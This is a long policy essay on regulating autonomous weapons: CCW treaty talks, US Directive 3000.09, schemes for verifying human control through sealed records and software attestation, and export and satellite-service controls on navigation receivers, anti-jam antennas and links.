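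The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that would matter most when a weapon is out of contact. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. If the link failed just before a soldier surrendered, the crew could not call off the attack.

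The second rule would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained such a restriction, but the July draft did not. The ICRC contrasts these objects with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. If the link fails after launch, the crew can usually still rely on its information about a tank, but its information about the bus may be out of date within the hour.

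This rule would not require a link and would reduce the need for one. A wrong position could still cause harm, since a tank may be parked beside a hospital or belong to the weapon's own side. The rule also depends on the software being able to recognize a tank reliably.

### What American policy requires when a link fails

The United States has opposed a binding treaty, but its policy addresses interference more explicitly than the rolling text does. The January 2023 edition of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and supply chain infiltration among the possible causes of a weapon's failure. It requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the damage an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.

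Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further instructions. A weapon whose link has failed cannot receive instructions, so it must end the engagement. Spoofing can defeat this safeguard just as it defeats a programmed perimeter.

The directive's rule on lost communications dates from the first edition, in 2012, and covers semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If the link degrades or fails, such a weapon must not select and engage targets by itself unless an authorized operator has already selected them. A drone with terminal guidance may finish its attack on the truck that its pilot marked, but it may not switch to a different truck after losing sight of the first. A semi-autonomous drone that reacts to jamming by looking for something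 new to attack, as Russian drones over Kyiv reportedly do, would break the rule.

The rule does not apply to weapons designed as autonomous, which may continue to select targets without a link. Most of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The exceptions include certain defensive weapons under human supervision, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

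The directive also requires new checks when a weapon is changed after passing its operational tests, including software tests to confirm that existing safety features still work. This is similar in purpose to the paragraph on modifications that the GGE dropped, although a test of safety features is not a legal review. The directive binds only the Pentagon, which can change it without approval from Congress or other countries.

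### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The CCW's review conference had to decide in November 2026 what to do with the GGE's report. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that his proposal also mentioned a "draft protocol", which would have pointed towards a treaty.

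The conference kept the two-year period but left out that commitment. According to the legal news service Jurist, the GGE is to draft an international instrument between 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) had quoted Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group, as also naming India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

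Far more states support a treaty. The seven countries behind the earlier proposal, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, led the effort for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward and pointed out that the need for consensus had ruled out more.

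The technical wording will matter more in a binding protocol than in a voluntary framework. Under a framework, a state can interpret "timely" deactivation or a "defined perimeter" much as it likes. A protocol would bind the states that joined it, and their lawyers would have to decide whether a two-hour timer is "timely" and whether a perimeter that fails under spoofing is "defined". Because the CCW works by consensus, the United States or Russia can block a binding text in 2028, as they did in 2026.

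## Checking compliance when autonomy is a matter of software

If the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce a binding protocol, each member will want to know whether the others obey it. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and may differ only in a single software setting, which Altmann and Sauer compare to a checkbox on a screen. An army can change that setting after the inspectors leave, so counting its drones or taking one apart cannot show how it will use them.

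### Missiles, launchers and software

Inspectors had a much easier task under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked that no truck left with a banned SS-20. The treaty permitted a similar-looking missile, the SS-25, which carried one warhead to the SS-20's three. Inspectors at missile bases could therefore tell the two apart inside their canisters by measuring neutrons, whereas software gives off no such signature.

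A banned missile is also slow to build and hard to move, so a sample reveals something about the whole stockpile. Suppose 10 of 200 canisters hold banned missiles and inspectors open 20 at random. The chance that they find at least one is

*P* = 1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 0.66

Suppose an army has installed an autonomous mode on 10 of its 200 drones. If it removes the mode the night before an inspection, the inspectors find nothing even if they open all 200, and the army can reinstall the mode within minutes.

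A treaty could instead ban something that inspectors can see. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that states worried about swarms could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Several Cold War treaties likewise banned whole classes of missiles, not just the nuclear-armed ones. But about 40 countries already own armed uncrewed aircraft, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, accepts that these countries will not give them up soon.

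A drone's components offer some evidence of autonomy. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed looking for specialized AI chips but acknowledged that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Terminal guidance uses the same chips, so finding one does not show that the drone selects its own targets. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that if a drone cannot receive remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. But as with the V2U's missing modem, such a drone could have been flying to stored coordinates.

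### Sealed records of human control

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed requiring a state to show, after a disputed attack, that a human had ordered it. The state would not have to prove that its weapon cannot act alone.

The control station would record the video on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It would also record codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps held on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. The state would keep these records. A tamper-resistant device with a published design, called a "glass box", would reduce the recording to a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the kind manufacturers sign when they release software, and store it with the time of the command. A second glass box would be on the weapon.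 An international treaty organization would collect the hashes and times but not the video.

Here is how the scheme might handle one attack by a reusable drone that carries a missile.

| Time | Event | What the equipment stores |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The operator and commander unlock the console with their keys | Both identity codes |
| 10:14:20 | The operator marks a truck | The video shown, the view of the operator's hands and the marking command |
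| 10:14:31 | The operator orders the attack | The console's glass box stores the time and a hash of the recording |
| 10:14:32 | The drone launches the missile | The drone's glass box stores the launch time and a hash of the drone's own data |
| 10:14:33 | The console sends its hash and time to the drone | The drone's glass box stores them, as evidence that the link was working |
| Next inspection | The treaty organization reads both glass boxes | Hashes and times only |
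| Eight months later | The organization asks for the original recordings | It hashes them again and compares the results |

The enemy might allege that the drone chose the truck by itself. If the new hashes match the old ones, nobody has altered the recordings since the day of the attack, and investigators can watch the operator mark the truck 12 seconds before the launch. Altmann expects the organization to wait months, but probably not much longer than a year, so that the recordings no longer help the enemy in battle.

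The organization could request records at random as well as after complaints. Random requests matter because states are reluctant to accuse each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever carried one out. If 1% of a state's attacks broke the rule and the organization requested 300 records at random, the chance of including at least one violation would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

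### Forged records

The hash is the strongest part of the scheme. Unless someone found a flaw in the hash function, a state would need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts to produce two different recordings with the same 256-bit hash, which is far too many to be practical.

A hash only protects a recording from later changes, so it will still match if the recording was false from the start. A program could select the target and issue the command while a soldier sat with both hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a command was a particular person's act. Inspectors would have to check that the glass box takes its data directly from the working console and that no other console can fire the weapon.

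Clock errors could also make it unclear whether the command came before the launch, as it must. In the example, the command comes only one second before the launch, but after a month without correction, the quartz clocks in two glass boxes could disagree by more than 100 seconds. Setting both clocks by satellite would expose them to spoofing. It would be safer for the drone's glass box to store the authenticated command before the launch, because the order of events would then not depend on either clock.

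A genuine record of a human command does not establish that the human judged the target properly. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause was the Pentagon's Maven targeting software processing old data that still classified the school as a military compound. A record of only the order to fire would not have shown the error. Gubrud and Altmann's version of the record would at least preserve what the operator saw, and they would require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment.

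### Missing and revealing records

One-way drones destroy their glass boxes on impact, so Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just beforehand. This requires a working link when jamming is most likely. If a pilot marks a truck and the link then fails, the surviving record shows which truck the pilot chose, but not whether the drone hit that truck or a similar one after losing sight of it. Fibre-optic drones fit the scheme best because they can send data until impact, but they also have the least need for autonomy.

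A state could hide violations among missing records. Suppose it carries out 1,000 attacks and jamming or damage normally destroys 20% of the records. Investigators would expect about 200 gaps, but that number would vary by a dozen or so in either direction by chance, so ten autonomous attacks with missing records would not stand out. If the treaty instead treated every missing record as a violation, an enemy could make a law-abiding state look guilty by jamming its drones.

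A complete record may also reveal how the weapon works. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security that affects any monitored agreement. Video from an attack could show from how far away the software can lock onto a vehicle, or which decoys fool it. A delay of eight months helps if the army has replaced the software by then, but many missiles stay in service for decades.

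Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal selected details. Their scheme needs a small addition to allow this, because a recording with parts cut out no longer matches the hash of the whole. The glass box could divide the recording into short pieces, hash each one, and then hash the list of hashes. The state could then hand over one piece of video with the hashes of the others, and investigators could verify that piece without seeing the rest.

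Altmann considers the extra cost negligible next to the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is reasonable for a large drone that carries missiles, but less so for a quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars. The 2013 proposal would register every remotely operated weapon and inspect its glass box periodically. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly two million drones that Ukraine contracted in 2024 would take inspectors about 170 working years. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors. Putting glass boxes only in the control stations would be far more practical, but they would record less about what the drone itself did.

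### Reading the code

Inspectors could examine the software without waiting for a disputed attack, but Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, points out that even clearly written code can be hard to interpret and that a state could obscure or encrypt it. Few armies would also want to show their code to foreigners.

Mittelsteadt therefore proposes opening only part of the system to inspectors. Designers would put the operating system and other secret software in closed "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that these might contain AI. The software that releases the weapon would be in an open "verification zone". A short program called a checkpoint would control which instructions may pass between the zones. For example, it might let navigation software send target coordinates but not an order to fire. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code and trace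 where an order to fire can come from.

A checkpoint on orders to fire could work for a drone that carries missiles, though most existing weapons would need a new design. It suits one-way drones badly because they attack by steering into the target, so there may be no separate order to block. Inspectors would instead have to examine the flight control and tracking software, which the owner most wants to hide. Even on a missile-carrying drone, the checkpoint can show that an order came from the ground station, but not whether a person or a program there gave it.

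### Proving which version is installed

Whatever the inspectors approve, the army can replace it through its normal update process. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the approved software and compare it with a new hash on later visits. A more secure version of this check, called remote attestation, works as follows:

1. The inspectors send the drone a random number that it has not seen before.
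2. A protected chip on the drone hashes the installed software.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together with a secret key that the drone's other software cannot read.
4. The inspectors check the signature and compare the hash with the one on file.

The random number stops the drone from repeating an answer it gave while it still had the approved software. But the owner keeps the chip for years and may be able to extract the key. The owner could also leave the approved computer in place to answer questions while a second one flies the drone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey about data centres, cites a judgment that the highest level of assurance is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes hardware attestation and continuous monitoring to detect deception. Drones are probably harder to monitor than data centres, because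 they move and many last only a few weeks.

Inspectors also can't tell from a changed hash what changed in the software. If an army updates its drones every two weeks, inspectors will receive 26 warnings a year for each type, most of them about harmless repairs. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could make other states think the army was breaking the agreement. They also mention storing the permitted code in read-only memory, which would prevent a quick conversion to autonomy but also keep the army from fixing security flaws.

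Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor trained on the faint radio emissions a computer gives off when it runs approved code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. The method is much harder to use on a battlefield, because radar jammers, power lines and ageing chips can all alter the readings. Even if only one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, daily checks on 10,000 drones would produce ten false alarms a day.

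### Demonstrations with the link cut

Inspectors could also test a drone's behavior without reading its code. They would choose one at random, let its crew fly it over a range with several dummy targets, cut the link and watch. The test could check compliance with a rule like the American one, under which a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link may attack only targets an operator has already selected. Mittelsteadt mentions control demonstrations only as an option for further study.

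If the drone attacks a vehicle that nobody has marked as a target, that would be strong evidence that it can select targets alone, whatever its owner has declared. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the army may have installed a harmless version of the software for the day, or the software may recognize the range from its coordinates and hold back from attacking. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars used similar software, which detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests were running.

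Repeating the test helps reveal rare faults but not deliberate cheating. If a fault makes 3% of flights end in an unauthorized attack, 30 test flights would miss it about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). Software that recognizes the test range and disables the prohibited behavior there would pass every flight.

### Would a mandatory live link help?

Listening for radio signals is an unreliable way for other states to check a rule that every weapon must stay in contact with its crew until impact. A weapon could comply without being detected, because fibre-optic drones emit no radio signal and a satellite terminal's upward beam is hard to detect from the ground. An encrypted transmission also looks the same whether it carries a pilot's commands or routine data from a drone that has chosen its own target.

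The rule would also leave every weapon exposed until impact to jamming, direction finding and the withdrawal of satellite service, and it would prohibit terminal guidance from finishing an attack after the link fails. An army under heavy jamming would be unlikely to accept such a rule.

A rule that requires contact only when a human selects the target would be much less restrictive than one requiring contact until impact. The pilot would mark the truck over a working link, the console would seal the record, and the drone could finish the attack alone. The rule would still prohibit a drone from searching for new targets after losing contact. Sealed records would therefore suit this rule better, although a drone could still switch to a different truck unseen.

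### Agreements with little verification

States often accept arms control rules that nobody can fully check. Wan and colleagues studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures don't show whether the agreements without verification worked.

Some weapons bans have no formal verification. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though they have no compliance measures. Lamberth and Scharre add that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions do not require formal inspections. A monitor run by non-governmental organizations does much of the checking for those two bans.

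The Biological Weapons Convention is the main warning against relying on a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Hiding an autonomous mode in a drone's software would require far fewer people and buildings than such a programme. Gubrud and Altmann argue, however, that militarily powerful autonomous weapons require extensive testing, which is hard to conceal. Their argument is convincing for large swarms, but less so for small drones that an army can test in combat.

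The success of arms control probably depends more on a weapon's military value than on verification. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. An unverified rule is therefore more likely to work where autonomy adds little, as in short-range attacks where the pilot can mark the target before the drone reaches the jammers, than in hunting moving vehicles 100 kilometres away.

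Fear of retaliation can also keep states to an agreement, but only if they can tell a violation from an accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities. That restraint collapsed after German bombers strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940, and Britain bombed Berlin in reply. A spoofed drone that attacks the wrong place could undo an agreement on autonomous weapons in the same way. A sealed record might help the drone's owner show that the attack was an error.

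### Notifications and incident reports

States could adopt some measures without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they exchange photographs and basic data on their remotely operated weapons, as European states have done for tanks, and let foreign observers attend exercises. These measures would reveal little about the software. Altmann also proposes that a trusted intermediary hold hashes of attack records, so that a state accused of an autonomous attack could later prove its recording was the original. A voluntary system cannot expose a state that withholds its records, but it could clear one that has been falsely accused, and it would let states test the equipment before a treaty relied on it.

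Other parties can check compliance with rules on visible behaviour without inspecting a weapon's software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships and signal that they are about to use force. A ship's crew can see whether an approaching vessel follows such rules, and if a software update changes the vessel's behaviour, other crews can see that too.

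Shared incident reports would have been useful in the Baltic states. A message giving a stray drone's type, warhead and intended route could help the country it entered decide how to respond. The launching army might hesitate to send one, because it would confirm to the enemy that jamming had worked, but the army could send it only to the country concerned. A harder problem is that a crew without a command link may not know its drone has strayed, so the neighbour's radar may well detect the drone before the army knows there is anything to report.

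*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends shared and anonymous channels for reporting AI incidents, so that states learn about each other's projects without exposing highly sensitive information. An anonymous report about a drone would be easy to trace if only one army in the war flew that drone. The same work considers whistleblowers a key part of checking compliance, and this idea applies better to weapons. A technician who has installed a hidden autonomous mode knows about something inspectors would struggle to find. Gubrud and Altmann propose that national laws require soldiers and citizens to report violations.

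## Limiting weapons by controlling receivers and satellite services

Inspectors may be unable to tell what a drone's software will do, but an exporter can refuse to sell navigation receivers to the drone's manufacturer, and a satellite operator can refuse to connect the drone to its network. Neither needs access to the drone. The operator of a communication network can identify its customers because their terminals transmit, so it can refuse service to some of them. Navigation satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver, so governments have mostly tried to control receivers rather than access to the signals.

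### Speed and altitude limits in civilian receivers

The best-known control is a few lines of code in the receiver. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* describes the Trimble Copernicus, a commercial receiver that stops supplying positions when it computes a speed above 1,000 knots (514 metres a second) or a height above 18,000 metres. Such limits are named after CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc.

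American arms rules once used almost the same figures but combined them differently. According to Inside GNSS, they covered receivers that worked both above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more, until a revision dropped that category. A Copernicus on a weather balloon drifting slowly at 30 kilometres would lose its position, although the arms rule would not have covered a receiver that worked only at such low speeds.

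Speed limits make sense against ballistic missiles. If air resistance is ignored, the greatest range of a rocket that burns out near the ground is about

*R* = *v*²/*g*

where *v* is its speed at burnout and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 514 metres a second the range is only 27 kilometres, and a range of 300 kilometres takes about 1,700 metres a second. A Shahed flies at 50. Many cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, so no speed limit can stop them without also stopping airliners.

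### What the current lists cover

Two groups of governments keep the main export control lists. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and large drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and civilian goods that have military uses. The table is based on the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022).

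| Entry | Receivers it covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR 11.A.3.a | Those for rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Parts of crewed aircraft or satellites |
| MTCR 11.A.3.b.1 | Airborne ones that work above 600 m/s | The same |
| MTCR 11.A.3.b.2 | Airborne ones that decrypt secure military or government signals | The same, and equipment for civil services |
| MTCR 11.A.3.b.3 | Airborne ones with special anti-jam features, such as a null-steering antenna | The same, and equipment for civil services |
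| Wassenaar 7.A.5.a | Those that decrypt ranging codes with an algorithm made for government use | None in the entry |
| Wassenaar 7.A.5.b | Those with adaptive antennas, which cancel signals from chosen directions | Simpler equipment that only filters, switches or combines signals from several antennas |

The MTCR entry has no altitude limit and covers all the global satellite navigation systems, including BeiDou, as well as regional ones such as India's NavIC. The Wassenaar entry on antennas is broader in that it has no exception for civil equipment and also covers receivers on the ground.

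The lists bind exporters only once governments put them into national law, which takes time. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the EU's November 2025 update used the Wassenaar list of December 2024. Members agreed another edition in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*.

Both lists also cover some substitutes for satellite navigation. The MTCR includes terrain-matching and image-matching equipment for its largest class of missiles and drones. Wassenaar's 2022 list covers software that removes a vehicle's own magnetic interference from magnetometer readings, a step that magnetic navigation needs. It also covers accelerometers whose error stays within 130 millionths of *g* over a year. An error of that size would put a drone about 230 metres off course in ten minutes. The accelerometer that drifted 1.8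 kilometres in the earlier example is nearly eight times worse, so that part of the entry would not cover it. It may still be good enough for a drone that finds its target by camera.

### Why cheap receivers escape the controls

The Shahed shows how much the MTCR entry leaves out. It flies far more than 300 kilometres but carries a warhead of well under 500 kilograms, so a receiver made for it falls outside the first line of the table. The annex has a separate category for long-range systems with lighter payloads, but the receiver entry doesn't refer to it. The drone is also too slow to meet the speed threshold, and an ordinary civil receiver needs no secret key.

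Multi-system receivers remove another form of control, the deliberate degradation of civil signals. Until May 2000 the United States degraded civil GPS, which caused errors of up to about 100 metres. A drone maker could now avoid such a measure with an inexpensive chip that also receives Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Degradation would work only if the different governments that own the four systems all agreed to it.

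Software-defined radios weaken the limits on receivers in a different way. They turn radio signals into numbers, and a program on an ordinary computer calculates the position. The program has a speed limit only if the programmer includes one. Both regimes exempt software in the public domain, so anyone can download a published receiver program and delete any limit in it. Building a receiver that works reliably on an accelerating missile still takes skill, but a state with a missile programme probably has people who can do it.

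Export controls may still delay a small group that cannot build its own equipment, and they make the best inertial sensors harder to buy. But the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement both work by consensus, so Russia, a member of both, can block changes. China, a major producer of electronics, belongs to neither.

### Anti-jam antennas

The antenna matters more than the receiver for drones, because an ordinary antenna leaves them vulnerable to jamming. The United States long treated advanced antennas as arms. The Office of Space Commerce (2022) gave one definition of such antennas: four or more elements, independently steered nulls more than 20 dB deep, and beam switching in under 50 milliseconds.

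The United States has since relaxed this rule. On 15 September 2025 it removed certain anti-jam antennas, and systems that protect satellite navigation from jamming and spoofing, from the munitions list to make civil navigation more resilient, according to the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Some anti-jam systems stayed on the list because they still give a critical military advantage. GPS World's *CRPAs for PNT removed from ITAR list* explains that the antennas moved to the Commerce Department's less restrictive rules, so exporters may still need a licence.

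Advocates of the change argued that American firms had been losing sales for no benefit. The RNT Foundation's *First Fix* (2025) claims that companies in other countries had sold such antennas "without restrictions for years". This is plausible for companies outside the Wassenaar member states, but hard to reconcile with the Wassenaar entry for companies inside them. Either way, Russia has kept adding protection to the Shahed's antenna despite sanctions.

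Withholding these antennas also may not make weapons safer. A drone with a poor antenna is less likely to reach its target and more likely to stray. The antenna also helps keep an autonomous weapon inside its permitted area. An arms control agreement might therefore reasonably require these antennas on a weapon while export rules prevent the buyer from getting them.

### Refusing or disabling the service

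Satellite operators have finer controls than exporters. As the disputes over Starlink showed, operators can serve only approved accounts, withhold service from certain areas and disconnect terminals moving faster than a set speed. These measures leave the hardware intact, and the operator can lift them within minutes.

An operator can go further and disable a terminal remotely by sending a command that erases its keys or software, as the KA-SAT attackers did to tens of thousands of modems. A manufacturer could also build a weapon to work only with a digitally signed permit that expires after, say, 30 days. If an armed group captured the weapon, the manufacturer would stop renewing the permit, and the weapon would stop working when the current one expired, on average 15 days after capture. The scheme needs a clock that the group cannot set back. It would also disable the weapons of a besieged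 ally that could not receive the next permit.

### Comparison with a treaty

| Test | Export controls | Control by an operator | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Governments agree the lists, and each licenses its own exporters | The company, its government or both | The states that negotiate and join it |
| Whom does it bind? | Exporters in participating states | Customers of one network | Member states |
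| Is it public? | The lists are; many licence decisions are not | The terms of service are; limits and exemptions often are not | The text is; evidence of compliance may not be |
| Can anyone reverse it? | A government can change the rule but cannot recall a receiver | The operator can, within minutes | A member can leave, usually after a notice period |
| Can users evade it? | By buying elsewhere, smuggling or writing software | By using another network, a captured terminal or no link | By hiding a software mode |

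Operator control does worst on the first test. Responsibility for the October 2026 limits is still disputed, and a customer who cannot tell whether the company or the president made a decision does not know where to appeal.

How easily a limit can be reversed matters most during a war. A satellite operator can change its limits overnight while its customer's drones are in the air, whereas a state that leaves the CCW stays bound for a year after giving notice, and for longer if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends.

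### The case for service controls

Armed groups do not join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and sanctioned states may ignore it, but both may rely on a commercial network they cannot replace. The network's provider can refuse them service within days, without waiting for consensus among states. The strongest example is the blocking of unregistered Russian terminals in February 2026.

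That success depended on a government that could say which terminals to approve. Without one, the operator has to guess who is using each terminal from its location and behaviour. Suppose a region has 10,000 terminals, 100 of which belong to an armed group. If the operator's software correctly flags 90% of the group's terminals and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the operator will disconnect 90 of the group's terminals and 198 belonging to other people, perhaps including clinics and aid workers. Refusing to supply known buyers is more reliable than judging users by their behaviour.

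Operators could make their controls more like law by publishing the rules, giving notice and letting an outside body hear appeals. A United Nations sanctions decision could require states to make their companies refuse to serve named groups. Neither change would let an operator tell which drones are autonomous.

### Allies, intruders and weapons without links

Service controls can endanger the people they are meant to protect. To exempt interceptors from a speed limit, as Ukraine needed in October, the operator has to lift the limit on some terminals and trust the army to use them only for defence. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, quotes American allies complaining: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." The risk of losing such customers may deter a company from restricting service, but it has less effect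 on a government.

A mechanism that can disable every terminal is also an obvious target for an intruder. The operator can reduce the danger by requiring signatures from two of three separate key holders. If each key independently has a 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief obtains at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single key. This protects against stolen keys, but not against a flaw in the software that checks the signatures.

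The most serious objection to service denial as arms control is that it most affects weapons under human control. Drones that choose their own targets can keep operating without the network, so the measure leaves the less supervised weapons in use.

Suppose a linked drone succeeds with probability *p* when the service works and never when it doesn't, while an autonomous one succeeds with probability *q* either way. The autonomous drone does better on average if the service is available for less than a share

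*a* = *q*/*p*

of missions. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 30%, the threshold is 60%. If better software raises *q* to 45%, the threshold rises to 90%, and even occasional restrictions could persuade an army to give up the link. The calculation leaves out cost, wrongful attacks and the law, any of which could outweigh it.

There is little evidence for this effect so far. Ukraine and its European partners responded to the October restrictions mainly by looking for other satellite networks. Russia's V2U drones no longer had modems by late 2025, months before SpaceX blocked Russian terminals, so the block cannot have caused that change.

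### Agreed limits on interference with satellites

An agreement not to interfere with satellites would make links more dependable and weaken this incentive, but states have made little progress towards one. The idea of preventing an arms race in space dates from 1978 and has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament since 1982, as Simonen recounts in the *Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies*. States still disagree about what a space weapon is and whether they need a definition.

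Russia and China's 2014 draft treaty defines the force it would ban as action intended to damage objects in space. Jamming a satellite for an hour probably falls outside that definition, since the satellite is unharmed afterwards, and jamming GPS receivers on the ground clearly falls outside it. The draft would also let states keep developing anti-satellite missiles on Earth.

Other governments prefer rules on behaviour. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on states not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The resolution received 155 votes in favour, and Russia and China voted against it. It is not binding and does not cover jamming. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union forbids harmful interference but leaves states largely free to use military radio as they choose.

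The 1972 treaty on missile defence is a narrower but more encouraging precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to check compliance. New START, which expired in February 2026, contained the same promise. Both sides had an interest in keeping that promise. A similar one could protect satellites that warn of nuclear attack, but Russia has less reason to protect a network that guides Ukrainian drones.

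A complete ban on interference would protect satellite-guided weapons, because jamming and spoofing are also used to defend against them. A country under nightly drone attack is unlikely to give up these defences. A more realistic agreement would prohibit destroying or permanently disabling satellites, allow local jamming, and limit how far the jamming spreads into neighbouring countries. Other states could verify this limit better than a rule about software, because a jammer has to transmit, which lets them locate it.

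Jamming is harder to confine when weapons have good antennas. By the earlier calculation, one watt can jam an unprotected receiver ten kilometres away. Jamming a drone at that distance takes 1,000 watts if its antenna weakens the jamming by 30 dB, and that much power can also jam an unprotected airliner up to 316 kilometres away. An airliner with an equally good antenna would be safe beyond about ten kilometres. This supports the American decision to ease exports of such antennas for civil use, even if some of them end up on drones.
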